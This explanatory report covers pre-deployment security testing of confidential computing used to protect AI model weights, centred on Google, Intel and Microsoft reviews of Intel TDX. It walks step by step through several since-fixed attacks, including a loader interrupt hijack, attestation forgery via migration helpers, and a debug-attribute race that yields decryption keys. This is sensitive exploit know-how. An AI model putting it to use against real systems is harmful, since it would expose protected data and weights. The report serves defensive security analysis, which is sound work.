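# Penetration testing of confidential computing before deployment, and what it can show about remaining vulnerabilities

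## What confidential computing protects and what a penetration test examines

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. It combines hardware isolation, which keeps other software on the machine away from the data, with encryption of the memory that holds the data. It appeals to developers of large AI models because they could run a model in someone else's data centre without giving the operator a copy. They most want to protect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and can try to train away its safeguards.

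The protection holds only if the chips, the firmware (the low-level software that runs on them) and the protocols between them have no exploitable flaws. Chip makers and cloud companies commission penetration tests to find such flaws before attackers do. These tests are authorised attempts to break a defined system within an agreed scope and time. There is a lot to examine, so the value of a clean result depends on what the testers looked at.

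### Why a model cannot run on encrypted weights

An owner can encrypt a model's weights on disk or in transit with an ordinary cipher such as AES, but the model cannot use them in that form. Running a model (inference) means multiplying its inputs by its weights, layer after layer. AES output looks like random bits, so multiplying by it produces noise. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains that the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights therefore sit in memory that the host's operating system can read. The hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs virtual machines, can also read that memory, as can any administrator or intruder who controls the operating system or the hypervisor.

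Fully homomorphic encryption avoids the decryption by letting a server add and multiply numbers it cannot read. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference, and it is still very slow. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 366.4 seconds just to process a 128-token prompt (roughly a hundred words) with a small open model on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, before generating any output. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) completed the same step, with the same model and prompt length, in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

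Fan and colleagues encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights in plaintext on the server, which is a more basic problem for anyone who wants to protect the weights. The multiplications would require even more computation if the weights were encrypted too.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) adds much less overhead. The processor still decrypts the weights, but only inside an isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Data pass through an encryption engine on their way to and from the memory chips, and the hypervisor and host operating system never hold the keys. A TEE that encloses a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine. Intel supports these with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD with SEV-SNP. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) took the security as given and measured only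 performance. Well-configured inference with TDX lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, against 30 to 40% with unmodified serving software.

The weights remain in plaintext inside the protected boundary of a trusted execution environment (TEE) for as long as the model runs. The TEE does not protect copies stored elsewhere, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup defeats the purpose of the TEE.

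### One session, part by part

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps for serving a model from a machine that someone other than the model's owner operates. Every step depends on some component being correct, and the weights are at risk if it isn't.

Before the virtual machine starts, its owner builds and signs a disk image for it, encrypts the model weights, and stores the key in a key-management service, with a policy on who may have it. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes an image that contains the inference server, start-up and attestation code, GPU libraries and little else, with remote login disabled. The owner has to trust the build environment, because an attacker who controls it can add malicious code to the image. Every later check will then pass, because the malicious image is the approved one.

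Next the operator boots the confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and blocks the host from accessing it, and the boot process records a cryptographic hash, called a measurement, of the software as it loads. TDX isolates the machine using a special processor mode and the TDX Module, Intel-signed software that runs between the hypervisor and its guests. The components that must be correct now include the isolation circuits, the memory-encryption engine, the processor's microcode (the replaceable internal code behind its more complex instructions), the TDX Module and its loader, and the firmware and kernel inside the virtual machine. The hypervisor starts the machine and can stop it at any moment, but the protection does not rely on the hypervisor being correct, because the designers assume that an attacker runs it.

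Large models need GPUs, so the isolation has to extend to the GPU too. An article in ACM Queue describes how NVIDIA's H100 does this. The GPU measures its own boot sequence, starting from a root of trust built into the die, and opens a secure session with the driver inside the CPU's TEE. This adds the GPU's boot code, firmware and driver to the list.

Attestation lets the owner check what the hardware is running. A verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the virtual machine returns signed evidence from the processor and the GPU, tied to that number so that nobody can replay an old answer. Attestation depends on the signing keys staying secret, because anyone who extracts one can forge a report for a machine with no protection at all. On some cloud services, a software component, rather than dedicated hardware, signs the report, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential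 VM attestation*, so that software must also be correct. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft standard for machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, also calls for a cryptographic binding between the processor, virtual machine and GPUs before any secret is released. Without one, an attacker might present a genuine report from a GPU that has nothing to do with the session.

The verifier compares the evidence with a list of approved values and rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware and disabled security features. This comparison establishes which firmware is running but not whether it has flaws, and the owner often has no way to inspect it. Census Labs evaluated attestation with Intel's and NVIDIA's services and found that the core steps worked as expected, but that nobody outside the vendors could independently verify the firmware at the root of the trust. Attestation does not detect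 flaws in code that has been signed, measured and approved, which is the main reason to test the code before deployment.

If the check succeeds, the key-management service releases the key. In the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the attestation report includes a fresh public key from inside the TEE, and the service encrypts its reply with that key so that only this TEE can read it. The service must validate reports correctly, and the people who can edit its policy must be honest and hard to impersonate. An attacker who has captured the owner's cloud administrator account can give himself the right to decrypt with a simple policy edit, without attacking a chip.

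The virtual machine then decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU. They pass through buffers that the host can read, so the driver encrypts them again before the transfer and the GPU decrypts them on arrival. Finally, the inference server starts accepting requests. It holds the weights in memory while processing input from untrusted users, so a bug in its request parsing could leak the weights even if the hardware works correctly.

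Together, these parts form the trusted computing base, which is the hardware, firmware and software that must be correct for the protection to hold. They come from several companies. One deployment in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* combines a Dell server, AMD processors, NVIDIA GPUs, and attestation and key-release services from Fortanix. A test that one of these companies commissions will ordinarily cover only its own part. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish systemic risks, which lie in the components that a deployment relies on, from introduced risks, which come from how someone assembled and configured them. A chip maker's penetration test can reveal systemic risks, but it cannot catch a careless key policy that a customer writes later.

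### The threat model sets the scope

Before testing begins, someone has to write a threat model, which lists the attackers and attacks the product should withstand. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* includes a host administrator who reads guest memory, a thief who takes unencrypted weights from a disk, and anyone else with privileged access to the host, the network or the storage. It excludes a malicious guest image, vulnerable inference code, a compromised key-release administrator, physical attack, and side channels (clues such as timing, from which an attacker can infer secret data). It also excludes denial of service, because the operator can always shut the machine down.

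Vendors differ on which attacks they aim to protect against. Intel's security objectives for TDX include protection against what the company calls "simple" physical attacks, such as memory probing and swapping memory modules, but it is debatable which other attacks count as simple. The difference matters for the most valuable models, because the research organisation RAND recommends TEEs that resist physical attack for weights that states may try to steal.

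The threat model also determines what counts as a finding. Vendors usually define a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker within the threat model can exploit. If testers recover a key by soldering wires to a circuit board, but the threat model excludes physical attacks, the vendor may have no obligation to fix the flaw or pay a bounty, and the product may still ship with a report that lists no vulnerabilities.

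### Kinds of security test

Penetration testers start from a claim, for instance that the hypervisor cannot read a guest's memory, and try to disprove it. The result shows only whether a particular team could do so with the access and time it had. In white-box testing, the team has the design documents and the source code. Without them, it works from the product as a customer receives it, and may spend most of its time finding out how the product works.

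A red team imitates a particular attacker and attacks a whole organisation or system. For example, it might test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model weights and whether anyone would notice. The team may never attack the TEE itself, because tricking an administrator who can edit the key policy is likely to be easier.

In a code audit, experts read the source code to find mistakes. They can examine code that hardly ever runs, such as the handling of rare errors, but they tend to miss flaws that appear only when the software runs on real hardware. In fuzzing, an automated tool feeds a program masses of generated inputs and checks for crashes or other misbehaviour. Fuzzing suits code that parses complicated messages, but it is poor at spotting a design that is insecure even when it works exactly as specified.

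A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the flaws they report, and it usually runs after release. Participants can use any method and have no deadline, but the vendor receives a report only if someone finds a flaw and prefers the vendor's payment to the alternatives. CRN's *5 Big Takeaways From Intel's 2020 Product Security Report* says that Intel increased its investment in product security, including its bounty programme, after two processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, became public in 2018.

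Who finds a flaw depends heavily on who can look for it. TechSpective's *Intel 2020 Product Security Report* (2021) states that Intel found about 7 out of 10 firmware vulnerabilities itself that year, while external researchers found more than 80% of those in drivers and software utilities. A likely explanation is that anyone can download and analyze a driver, but firmware source code mostly stays inside the company. The figures are old. They also count only flaws that somebody found, so a low count of firmware flaws found by outsiders does not show that few remain.

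### What testers can reach at each stage, and what a vendor can still repair

A chip takes years to develop, and both the material available to testers and the cost of a repair change during that time. Firmware work runs alongside most of the hardware work, so the stages overlap more than a table can show.

| Stage | What testers can examine | How the vendor repairs a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Specifications and the threat model, on paper | Change the specification |
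| Design before silicon | The hardware's source code, in simulation or on an emulator | Edit the design before manufacture |
| First silicon | Real chips, often with debugging access; timing and power use become measurable | Revise the chip, or work around the flaw in microcode or firmware |
| Firmware | Source code and compiled code, on simulators and later on chips | Sign and ship a new version |
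| Production | Locked chips with production keys, in complete servers | Update firmware or microcode; make a new chip if the flaw is in fixed circuits |
| Deployment | Anything a customer or an outside researcher can buy or rent | As in production, but every operator must install the update |

Intel's *Security Development Lifecycle* divides the company's process into six phases: planning and assessment, architecture, design, implementation, security validation, and release and post-deployment. TechSpective's *Better Security Through the Security Development Lifecycle* (2021) places penetration testing and fuzzing in the validation phase. Most of the design is settled by then, so a company that waited until validation to think like an attacker would find its worst mistakes when they were most expensive to fix.

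According to Nagaraju Kodalapura, who leads a group of offensive security researchers at Intel, his colleagues in the INT31 team reviewed the architecture and threat model of TDX well before the design phase. They resolved several problems that Intel had classed as blocking the product's release. Much later, the team recreated a cloud set-up with locked production processors and production keys, and attacked it. Using locked processors matters because engineering samples often have debugging features enabled that are disabled on customers' chips, so a result on one may not carry over to the other.

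In between, INT31 ran five hackathons, events at which product engineers and security specialists hunt for vulnerabilities by any means available. The targets included the TDX Module, its loader, the Linux software around them and the complete path through the platform. The hackathons produced 76 vulnerabilities and 12 architectural recommendations, and Kodalapura reports that Intel dealt with them in its fourth-generation Xeon server processors and later ones. This is Intel's account of its own work. If the number is accurate, the search was productive, but the structured process that the hackathons supplemented had not yet caught those 76 vulnerabilities. Intel also brought in outsiders, including Google, whose engineers reviewed TDX before its first release.

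One case from Kodalapura's account shows why a flaw's location matters more to its repair than its seriousness does. SGX-Step was a known attack on SGX, Intel's earlier TEE technology, in which a malicious host interrupts the protected program about once per instruction and watches it advance. While Intel was still defining the TDX architecture, INT31 checked whether the same technique would work there and found that it would. Intel put the countermeasure into the TDX Module, which is software that Intel can replace on processors already in service. If the countermeasure had been built into circuits, a later improvement to it might have had to wait for the next chip.

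After a chip is sold, the vendor can usually still fix the code it loads, including signed modules, firmware and microcode. A microcode update can change how some instructions behave or turn off a feature, sometimes slowing the chip. It cannot rewrite boot code in read-only memory, change the memory-encryption engine's method of encryption, or replace secrets burned into the chip at the factory. Unless engineers find a workaround, a flaw in any of these can be fixed only in new chips, and existing chips will still have it.

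Correcting the firmware does not always repair the damage, though. Suppose that a bug in replaceable firmware let an attacker extract a chip's attestation key. The vendor can correct the firmware in a week, but the owner can no longer trust a report signed with that key, because the attacker can sign one too. Somebody then has to revoke the key, and if the hardware cannot generate a new one that verifiers will accept, the chip can no longer serve as a TEE, even with correct firmware.

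Installing an update is also not enough, because the operator, whom the owner does not trust, can usually reinstall an old version unless the hardware blocks it. NVIDIA lists firmware revocation among its GPUs' security features for such cases. The owner's key policy must also stop approving the old version. Otherwise, an attacker can start a retired TEE image with a known flaw, and the key-management service will release the key because the image's attestation correctly identifies it as an approved version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

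## Google's review of Intel TDX before its first release

Google spent nine months of 2022 looking for flaws in version 1.0 of Intel's TDX while Intel was still preparing it for release. This review is the fullest public example of testing confidential computing before production. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes the work over 80 pages, with extracts from the code. Google wanted to offer TDX to its cloud customers as assurance that Google itself could not read their data, so it had a good reason to search thoroughly. However, both companies also had a reason to want the product to pass.

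### The team and its access

Three of the five authors came from Google Cloud's security team and two from Project Zero, Google's group for finding unknown flaws in widely used products. Intel gave them public and private design documents and the pre-release source code of the main software components. Google and Intel shared an issue tracker and held regular technical meetings, so the reviewers could ask an Intel engineer what an ambiguous piece of code was for.

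Intel did not give Google's reviewers a machine that could run TDX. The reviewers tried some attacks in Simics, Intel's software simulator, and Intel's engineers repeated some of the experiments on real chips. The review was therefore a white-box examination of code and design, with a little penetration testing in simulation.

Google's review was one of three outside or adversarial tests of TDX before its release. According to Intel's account, posted by CRob, the other two were the work of Intel's INT31 team and two rounds in which Intel invited bug-bounty hunters to attack TDX in simulation.

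### What the reviewers examined, and how

TDX treats the BIOS, the firmware that configures a machine at power-on, as hostile. Intel therefore has to establish trust after untrusted code has already run, and it does this with a chain of four components:

- **MCHECK**, a program inside the processor's encrypted microcode update, checks that the BIOS has configured the memory and the security settings safely.
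- **The start-up loader** (Intel's "non-persistent SEAM loader") installs the persistent loader in a reserved region of memory that the operating system cannot touch.
- **The persistent loader** checks Intel's signature on the TDX Module and installs it in the same region.
- **The TDX Module** creates and manages the confidential virtual machines.

A flaw in any of these can undermine everything that loads after it.

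The reviewers never saw MCHECK's code, so they worked from documents and from what Intel's engineers told them. They thought of an attack in which a malicious BIOS requests a drop in the processor's voltage just before MCHECK starts, so that the voltage falls while MCHECK is running and causes an error. They could not test this attack because they had no hardware.

For the start-up loader, the reviewers traced every input an attacker can give it. It takes explicit input from only six registers, but the attacker also controls the configuration of the whole machine around it. For the persistent loader, they concentrated on the signature check and confirmed that the loader copies the TDX Module into protected memory before checking it, so the host cannot swap the code after the check. They also ran Wycheproof, a public set of tests for cryptographic edge cases, against Intel's signature library.

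The TDX Module is a large C program, and the reviewers read much of it by hand with the help of two tools, weggli and Frama-C. Weggli searches source code for patterns, and a query for functions that return early found one that exits on an error without releasing a lock. Frama-C tries to prove that a C program has no undefined behaviour. The reviewers marked the host's inputs as hostile and analysed most of the functions that the host can call. They found no real bugs with Frama-C, but the module handles raw memory so often that they had to model many accesses to suppress false alarms, and they wrote that full confidence would take more work. They could not fuzz the module because they had nothing suitable to run it on.

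The reviewers also had to consider the processor's settings. This generation of Xeon has nearly 3,000 model-specific registers, which control the processor's features, and a malicious hypervisor can change many of them without the TDX Module detecting it. Some of these changes take effect while the module is running. The reviewers filtered the list by description and by how much of the chip each register affects, then examined the ones that looked dangerous. These included registers that hold a memory address. If an attacker could point one at protected memory, they might be able to make the processor read or write there.

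### From 81 attack vectors to ten vulnerabilities

The review covered 81 potential attack vectors, or routes an attacker might use to reach something TDX protects. It confirmed ten security issues and led to five defence-in-depth changes, which add obstacles for an attacker without fixing a known hole. These figures don't give a pass rate, because one vector can yield several flaws or none, and the reviewers chose the vectors themselves. The published report does not list the 81 vectors, and it leaves out some of the flaws for brevity.

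The examples it does give show that the reviewers dismissed vectors on very different grounds. They ruled one out from the code alone. Each processor core keeps a cache of recent address translations, and software that changes a mapping normally has to make the other cores discard their old copies. The TDX software skips this step for its temporary mappings of host memory. This looks like a bug, but each core has its own range of addresses for those mappings, so no other core can hold an outdated copy. Intel's engineers agreed that this was safe.

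For the registers that hold addresses, the reviewers relied on Intel's verification that the hardware rejects values pointing into protected memory. Intel's finding may well be right, but the reviewers could not test it themselves.

The reason for dismissing another bug applies only to particular hardware. The function that checks addresses supplied by the host had a misplaced "minus one", which could have let a forbidden address through. Intel's engineers found that no current chip has the combination of values needed to trigger it. They promised to clean up the code anyway, which was sensible because a later chip might have that combination.

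The reviewers called at least one flaw a vulnerability even though they could not find a way to exploit it. The TDX Module keeps a count of the virtual processors that might still be using old address translations, and the reviewers found a sequence of calls, spread across several cores, that leaves a running virtual processor out of this count. Google Project Zero describes all ten confirmed issues as vulnerabilities, so that total may include flaws that nobody had shown to be exploitable.

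Aktas and colleagues describe three coding errors in the TDX Module. Intel had already found two of them independently, including the unreleased lock.

Intel fixed nine of the ten issues by changing TDX code. For the tenth, it changed its guide for companies that write BIOSes. TDX is designed to protect against a malicious BIOS, which can ignore the guide, so this change stops an attacker only if a trusted component, such as MCHECK, enforces the rule.

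All ten repairs were in place before the processors' production release in January 2023. The timing of the five defence-in-depth changes is less clear. Google Project Zero describes them as changes to later versions of TDX, but Intel has said it addressed every improvement area before launch.

### Hijacking an interrupt on the exit path

The most serious flaw was in the start-up loader, one of the Intel-signed programs called authenticated code modules. The processor runs these modules in a privileged mode that lets them write to the memory reserved for the persistent loader and the TDX Module.

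When a processor hits an error, such as an invalid address, it raises an exception and looks in the interrupt descriptor table for the address of the code that should handle it. Whoever controls that table decides what code runs next, so the start-up loader replaces the host's table with an empty one as soon as it starts. If an exception occurs after that, the processor finds no handler, fails again and shuts the machine down, which a hostile host could do anyway.

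The trouble came at the end, when the loader had to give the host its settings back. It restored the host's interrupt table first. It then loaded the address of another of the host's tables, the global descriptor table, cleared the registers, and executed the instruction that gives up the privileged mode. This order is safe only if none of the instructions after the first one can fail. But the host had supplied the values they used, so an attacker who controlled the host could make one fail:

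1. The attacker calls the loader and passes it an address for the global descriptor table that is not a valid 64-bit address.
2. The loader does its work and restores the attacker's interrupt table.
3. The loader tries to load the invalid address, and the processor raises an exception.
4. The processor looks up the handler in the attacker's table and jumps to the address it finds there, still in privileged mode.

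At that moment the processor can reach only the loader's own image in memory, so the attacker must put the malicious table there. Intel's signature covers the image except for an 832-byte scratch area, which is more than enough room for the table. Aktas and colleagues wrote a demonstration that took control of execution in Simics. The attack may have been harder on a real chip, where the signature check itself uses part of the scratch area.

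An attacker who exploited the flaw could run any code in the privileged mode, tamper with TDX before it started, and so compromise every confidential virtual machine on the computer. Intel scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The flaw never received a public identifier because it existed only in pre-release code.

The reviewers then looked for other ways to cause an exception in the same window and found one. The host also supplies the return address for the final exit instruction, and if that address is invalid, the instruction fails before it drops the privilege.

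Both repairs were small. Intel changed the code to restore the interrupt table after the step that could fail, and made the loader check the return address on entry.

An attacker can still load an old version of the loader, because TDX keeps no permanent list of revoked versions. The processor records the lowest security version that has run since the machine started, and later code cannot raise that number. Attestation reports include the number, so an owner can use a key policy to reject a machine that has run a vulnerable loader.

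The finding also exposed a design problem. Every authenticated code module runs with the same privilege, so a flaw in any of them could compromise TDX just as thoroughly. The reviewers knew of four other modules that can load on these processors. They did not examine those modules, although earlier researchers had found vulnerabilities in some of them.

### Why most of the flaws were errors of logic

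Only two of the ten issues were memory-safety errors, in which a program misuses memory, for instance by writing past the end of an array or using a block it has already released. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes, which C permits. Aktas and colleagues found that logic errors were by far the most common class, and attributed them to the complexity of Intel's processors and of TDX in particular.

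In the exit-path flaw, for example, each instruction did what Intel's manuals describe, but the instructions were in the wrong order. A loader written in Rust would still have needed the same privileged instructions, and the Rust compiler does not check whether one of them can fail while a hostile interrupt table is active.

Another flaw arose because the start-up loader left a single configuration bit unset. Processors have performance counters, and the host can make the processor write a record to memory when one overflows. Whenever the persistent loader ran, the processor was supposed to save the host's counter settings and load safe ones, but the start-up loader had enabled only the saving. A malicious host could therefore choose an address and make the processor write partly host-controlled data there while the persistent loader was running. The reviewers did not try to exploit this,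 because an attacker would also have needed to find the loader's randomised location in memory.

A third flaw came from a design change. Intel originally designed TDX to protect each line of memory with a 28-bit cryptographic code. It later added an alternative that works with more kinds of memory and uses a single bit to mark a line as belonging to TDX. A privileged attacker could still turn off the memory's error correction. This mattered much less with the 28-bit code, which similarly detects tampering. With the single bit, one flip could be enough to get past the check, and an attacker can flip bits with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Intel locked the relevant settings and made MCHECK verify them.

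These flaws are hard for automated tools to find. Frama-C looks for undefined behaviour in C, but the exit-path flaw was in assembly code and the other two were in the hardware configuration. A pattern search finds only the patterns someone thought to look for. Fuzzing might have done better on the exit path, since an invalid address is the sort of input a fuzzer tries. But the loader is designed to shut the machine down on almost any exception, so a fuzzer that only detected crashes would probably not have distinguished a dangerous shutdown from a safe one.

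Tools were more useful once a person understood a flaw. After the reviewers reported the problem with the performance counters, Intel extracted the processor configurations for the persistent loader and the TDX Module and compared them to find other unexpected differences.

The two-in-ten figure needs some caution, partly because ten is a small number. The reviewers looked hard for typical C mistakes in the TDX Module, but they could not fuzz, which is one of the best ways to find such mistakes. Intel had also been removing bugs before and during the review, so the figure describes the flaws left for outsiders to find, which may be a different mix from the flaws Intel's programmers originally made. Still, a safer language would not have prevented most of this review's findings. The reviewers suggested that formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, might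 be worthwhile for the loaders and the TDX Module because they are fairly small.

### The reviewers' verdict and the parts they did not see

Aktas and colleagues were impressed by the quality of the TDX Module's code and concluded that TDX, as deployed on these processors, "meets a high security bar". According to Intel, Andrés Lagar-Cavilla, a principal engineer at Google Cloud, went a little further, saying that the review had achieved its aim of providing assurance that TDX was secure and had no obvious defects. When Google Cloud launched its first confidential virtual machines with TDX, it told customers that Project Zero had helped perform a "full security audit", which had identified "a handful of improvements".

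Calling the review "full" seems inconsistent with the report. The reviewers wrote that they had focused on the most important areas and that some aspects of the review relied on trust. They did not examine the microcode, the circuits that implement TDX, or the "uncore", which is everything on the chip outside the processor cores, including the memory controller. They also left out the BIOS, the hypervisor, the changes to Linux, and the separate component that signs attestation reports.

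Physical attacks were out of scope too. AIwire's *Intel's TDX Goes Through the Grind Ahead of Mass Release to Cloud* (2023) listed malicious hardware among the attacks the reviewers tested, but they had excluded it because they had no machines to test on.

Google's reviewers did examine some leaks that the design permits and Intel did not intend to close. The hypervisor can temporarily block a page of a guest's memory and is notified when the guest next tries to use it. Suppose a cryptographic program runs code on one page when a bit of its secret key is 0 and on another page when the bit is 1. By blocking both pages and watching which one the guest tries to use, the hypervisor can work out the key bit by bit. The reviewers left it to the guest's software to avoid such patterns. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) takes the same position in response to researchers who claimed that a malicious host could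 infer sensitive data from real workloads by observing their memory accesses.

The review's most important omission is MCHECK. The rest of TDX relies on it, and so do several of the review's conclusions, because the reviewers often dismissed a dangerous setting on the grounds that MCHECK checks it. Intel's staff did attack MCHECK, which Kodalapura lists among the targets of the company's hackathons. The Google team could not confirm how robust MCHECK's checks were and strongly encouraged Intel to publish the source code. Google had a working machine to test on when it reviewed TDX 1.5 in 2025, but *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MCHECK source was still unavailable.

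## Two reviews of Intel TDX 1.5 and what the first left behind

Microsoft and Intel reviewed TDX 1.5 together before its release. Google then reviewed the production version in 2025 and found five more vulnerabilities, one of which gave a malicious host complete access to a confidential virtual machine. The two published reports don't contain enough detail to show whether the first team overlooked all five.

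### The features that version 1.5 added

Cloud companies regularly move running virtual machines from one computer to another, for instance to replace hardware. With an ordinary virtual machine, the two hypervisors copy the memory across. TDX is designed to protect a virtual machine even if both hypervisors are hostile, so in version 1.5 the TDX Module on the source computer encrypts the virtual machine's memory and internal records. The hosts carry the encrypted data to the destination, where another copy of the TDX Module decrypts it and rebuilds the virtual machine. Intel calls this live migration because the virtual machine keeps running for most of the process.

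The two computers also have to agree on keys. Each host starts a small helper virtual machine, which Intel calls a migration TD, and binds it to the virtual machine being moved. The two helpers attest to each other, check a migration policy and exchange the session keys, all without involving the virtual machine being moved.

Version 1.5 also introduced partitioning, which divides one confidential virtual machine into as many as four. The main one manages the others, which can run older operating systems that don't support TDX. A third feature lets the operator replace the TDX Module without shutting down the virtual machines that depend on it.

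Swidowski and colleagues counted 34,862 lines of code added to the TDX Module since version 1.0, of which about 8,000 are tables and definitions. Some of the remaining code does risky work when a host imports a virtual machine. The host sends the module a large, complicated package of internal records, and the module has to parse it, check each value, and write the values into structures that it will later rely on.

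### How the two reviews compare

*Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes the first review. *Intel and Microsoft joint security review of Intel TDX 1.5* (Bryant, 2024) confirms that the review took place before the release.

| | Microsoft and Intel | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Code | TDX 1.5 before release | TDX 1.5 in production |
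| Time | Four months, ending in a two-week on-site hackathon | Five months in 2025 |
| Named authors | Three from Microsoft, two from Intel | Five from Google |
| Access | Source code, design documents, processor specifications, regular meetings with Intel | Source code, documents, guidance from Intel, a server that could run TDX |
| Scope | The TDX Module and both loaders: all code new since 1.0 and most of the older code | The TDX Module, mainly the changes since 1.0, and a brief review of the loaders |
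| Left out | MCHECK; the SGX part of attestation | MCHECK; the SGX component that signs attestation reports; the migration helper; host and guest software; leaks through memory-access patterns |
| Methods | Manual review of code and design; tests in an emulator | Manual review; experiments and exploits on real hardware; static analysis; AI tools |
| Findings | 29 attack vectors, 6 vulnerabilities, 15 recommendations | 5 vulnerabilities, 11 numbered lesser items |

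*Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) gives a higher count of Google's lesser findings: 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements. The counts may differ because some of the 11 numbered items cover several cases and Google's recommendations are separate.

The biggest practical difference was the equipment. Microsoft's team wrote an emulator called Cornelius, which runs the persistent loader and the TDX Module on a Windows computer without TDX hardware. It can save and restore the machine's state, which makes fuzzing easier, and it detects many memory errors as they happen. Google's team had a real server and wrote a toolkit called TDXplore, which lets short Python scripts call the TDX Module's functions directly. The team could put a virtual machine into an unusual state, try something the designers hadn't expected, and see what a production copy of the module did.

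The real server also helped Google rule out attacks. The reviewers found code that seemed to leak the hypervisor's memory to a guest, but when they ran an exploit for it on the server, nothing leaked. Intel then explained that when the processor enters a guest, it stops the behaviour the exploit relied on.

The reviewers dismissed another attack because it would take too long. TDX encrypts each exported page with a key and a counter, and an attacker who could export the same page twice with the same counter value could tell whether its contents had changed. The module never checks whether the counter has wrapped around to an earlier value. But the counter has 2^64 possible values, and each call can advance it by at most 512. If each call takes 10,000 processor cycles, as the reviewers assumed, wrapping the counter around would take about 2,285 years at 5 billion cycles per second.

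The counts of six and five vulnerabilities are a poor guide to which team did better, because they depend on what Intel agreed to call a vulnerability. The first team's six include a way for one cloud customer to shut down another customer's virtual machines. Google found two ways for a host to crash the TDX Module, but Intel didn't count them because denial of service is outside its threat model. Google also found another bug that leaked much the same internal data as one of its five vulnerabilities, but Intel classed it as a lesser item.

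### What Microsoft and Intel found

Four of the first review's six vulnerabilities were in live migration. One let a host forge attestation. The owner of a virtual machine decides whether to trust its migration helper by looking at the machine's attestation data. During a migration, though, only the helper protects that data. A malicious host could exploit this circularity as follows:

1. The host creates its own virtual machine and binds a malicious helper to it. The helper gives the host the session key.
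2. The host exports the virtual machine, decrypts its records and replaces its measurements with those of a victim's machine.
3. It encrypts the records again and imports them. The virtual machine now has a false identity.
4. The virtual machine requests an attestation report, and the TDX Module supplies one containing the false measurements.
5. The victim's key-release service accepts the report and hands over the secrets.

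The whole attack could run on one computer. It worked even on virtual machines whose owners had turned migration off, because the import function, unlike the export function, did not check that the virtual machine was migratable. Intel fixed the forgery by preventing a migration from changing the record of which helper is bound to the virtual machine, and added the missing check to the import function.

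Two more of the flaws involved a feature for reattaching a helper. The worse one let a host attach a malicious helper to a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. Intel removed the feature. The fourth migration flaw was a set of missing checks on imported values. One value was an index that should have been between 0 and 3, and a larger number made the module access memory outside its own tables.

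The fifth flaw let a host take over the TDX Module using a tracing feature that records in memory what the processor executes. A host could create a debuggable virtual machine, turn on tracing in its saved settings and choose an address inside the module's memory for the log. When the module loaded those settings to start the virtual machine, tracing began before the processor had left its privileged mode. The processor then wrote the log over the module's memory, and the host could influence what the log contained.

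The last flaw was in a processor instruction that ordinary virtual machines could also execute. A hypervisor that did not recognise the instruction would shut the virtual machine down, along with any other customers' programs inside it.

Intel gave all six flaws public identifiers, which it had not done for the worst flaw in the pre-release code of TDX 1.0. Some of the affected code may therefore have reached customers before Intel repaired it. Bryant quotes Yair Netzer, one of the Microsoft authors, as saying he was "very confident, after this hackathon, with this technology".

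### Switching a virtual machine from "migratable" to "debug"

Google's worst finding scored 7.9 out of 10 for severity, the same as the highest-scoring flaw in the first review. It involves two of the attributes that TDX records for every confidential virtual machine. The "migratable" attribute lets the host move the machine, and the "debug" attribute lets the host read its memory, which helps developers but removes all the protection. Attestation reports include both attributes, so a careful owner would never send secrets to a machine in debug mode. TDX also does not allow a machine to have both attributes at once.

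A host can set up a virtual machine by initialising a new one with its own parameters or by importing one from elsewhere. Both processes start with an empty machine that the TDX Module has marked "uninitialised", and the module checks for that mark before it begins either one.

Importing takes time, so Intel made it interruptible. The first bundle of records fills three pages of 4 kilobytes each. After a page, the module checks whether the processor has other work waiting, and if so, it saves its progress and returns control to the host. The machine is still marked "uninitialised" during this pause, so the host can call the other function, the one for new machines, on a virtual machine that is only partly imported. A malicious host at the destination would proceed like this:

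1. The host floods the processor with interrupts and starts to import the victim's virtual machine.
2. The module reads the second page, which contains the attributes. It checks that "migratable" is on and "debug" is off, stores them, and pauses because of the interrupts.
3. The host calls the initialisation function with "debug" on and "migratable" off. It also supplies an invalid value for a later parameter.
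4. The module accepts the attributes, since a machine that isn't migratable may be in debug mode, and stores them over the imported ones. It then reaches the invalid value and returns an error, but it does not undo the change.
5. The host resumes the import. The module finishes it without checking the attributes again.
6. The host asks for the key that decrypts the migration bundles. The module gives it out only for machines in debug mode, and this machine now qualifies.

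The attack needs the invalid value in step 3 because if the initialisation succeeded, the module would mark the machine "initialised" and the import could not continue. Security researchers call this kind of flaw "time-of-check to time-of-use" because the attacker changes something after the program checks it and before the program uses it.

The attack damages the imported copy because the initialisation function also resets the copy's number of virtual processors to zero, but the attacker doesn't need that copy. With the key, the host can decrypt the victim's data and build another virtual machine from it, or cancel the migration and use stolen passwords against the original.

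Swidowski and colleagues wrote a working exploit that used one server as both the source and the destination of a migration. With this setup, the host can also leave a migration unfinished and keep exporting pages of memory on demand to see what the victim's machine is doing.

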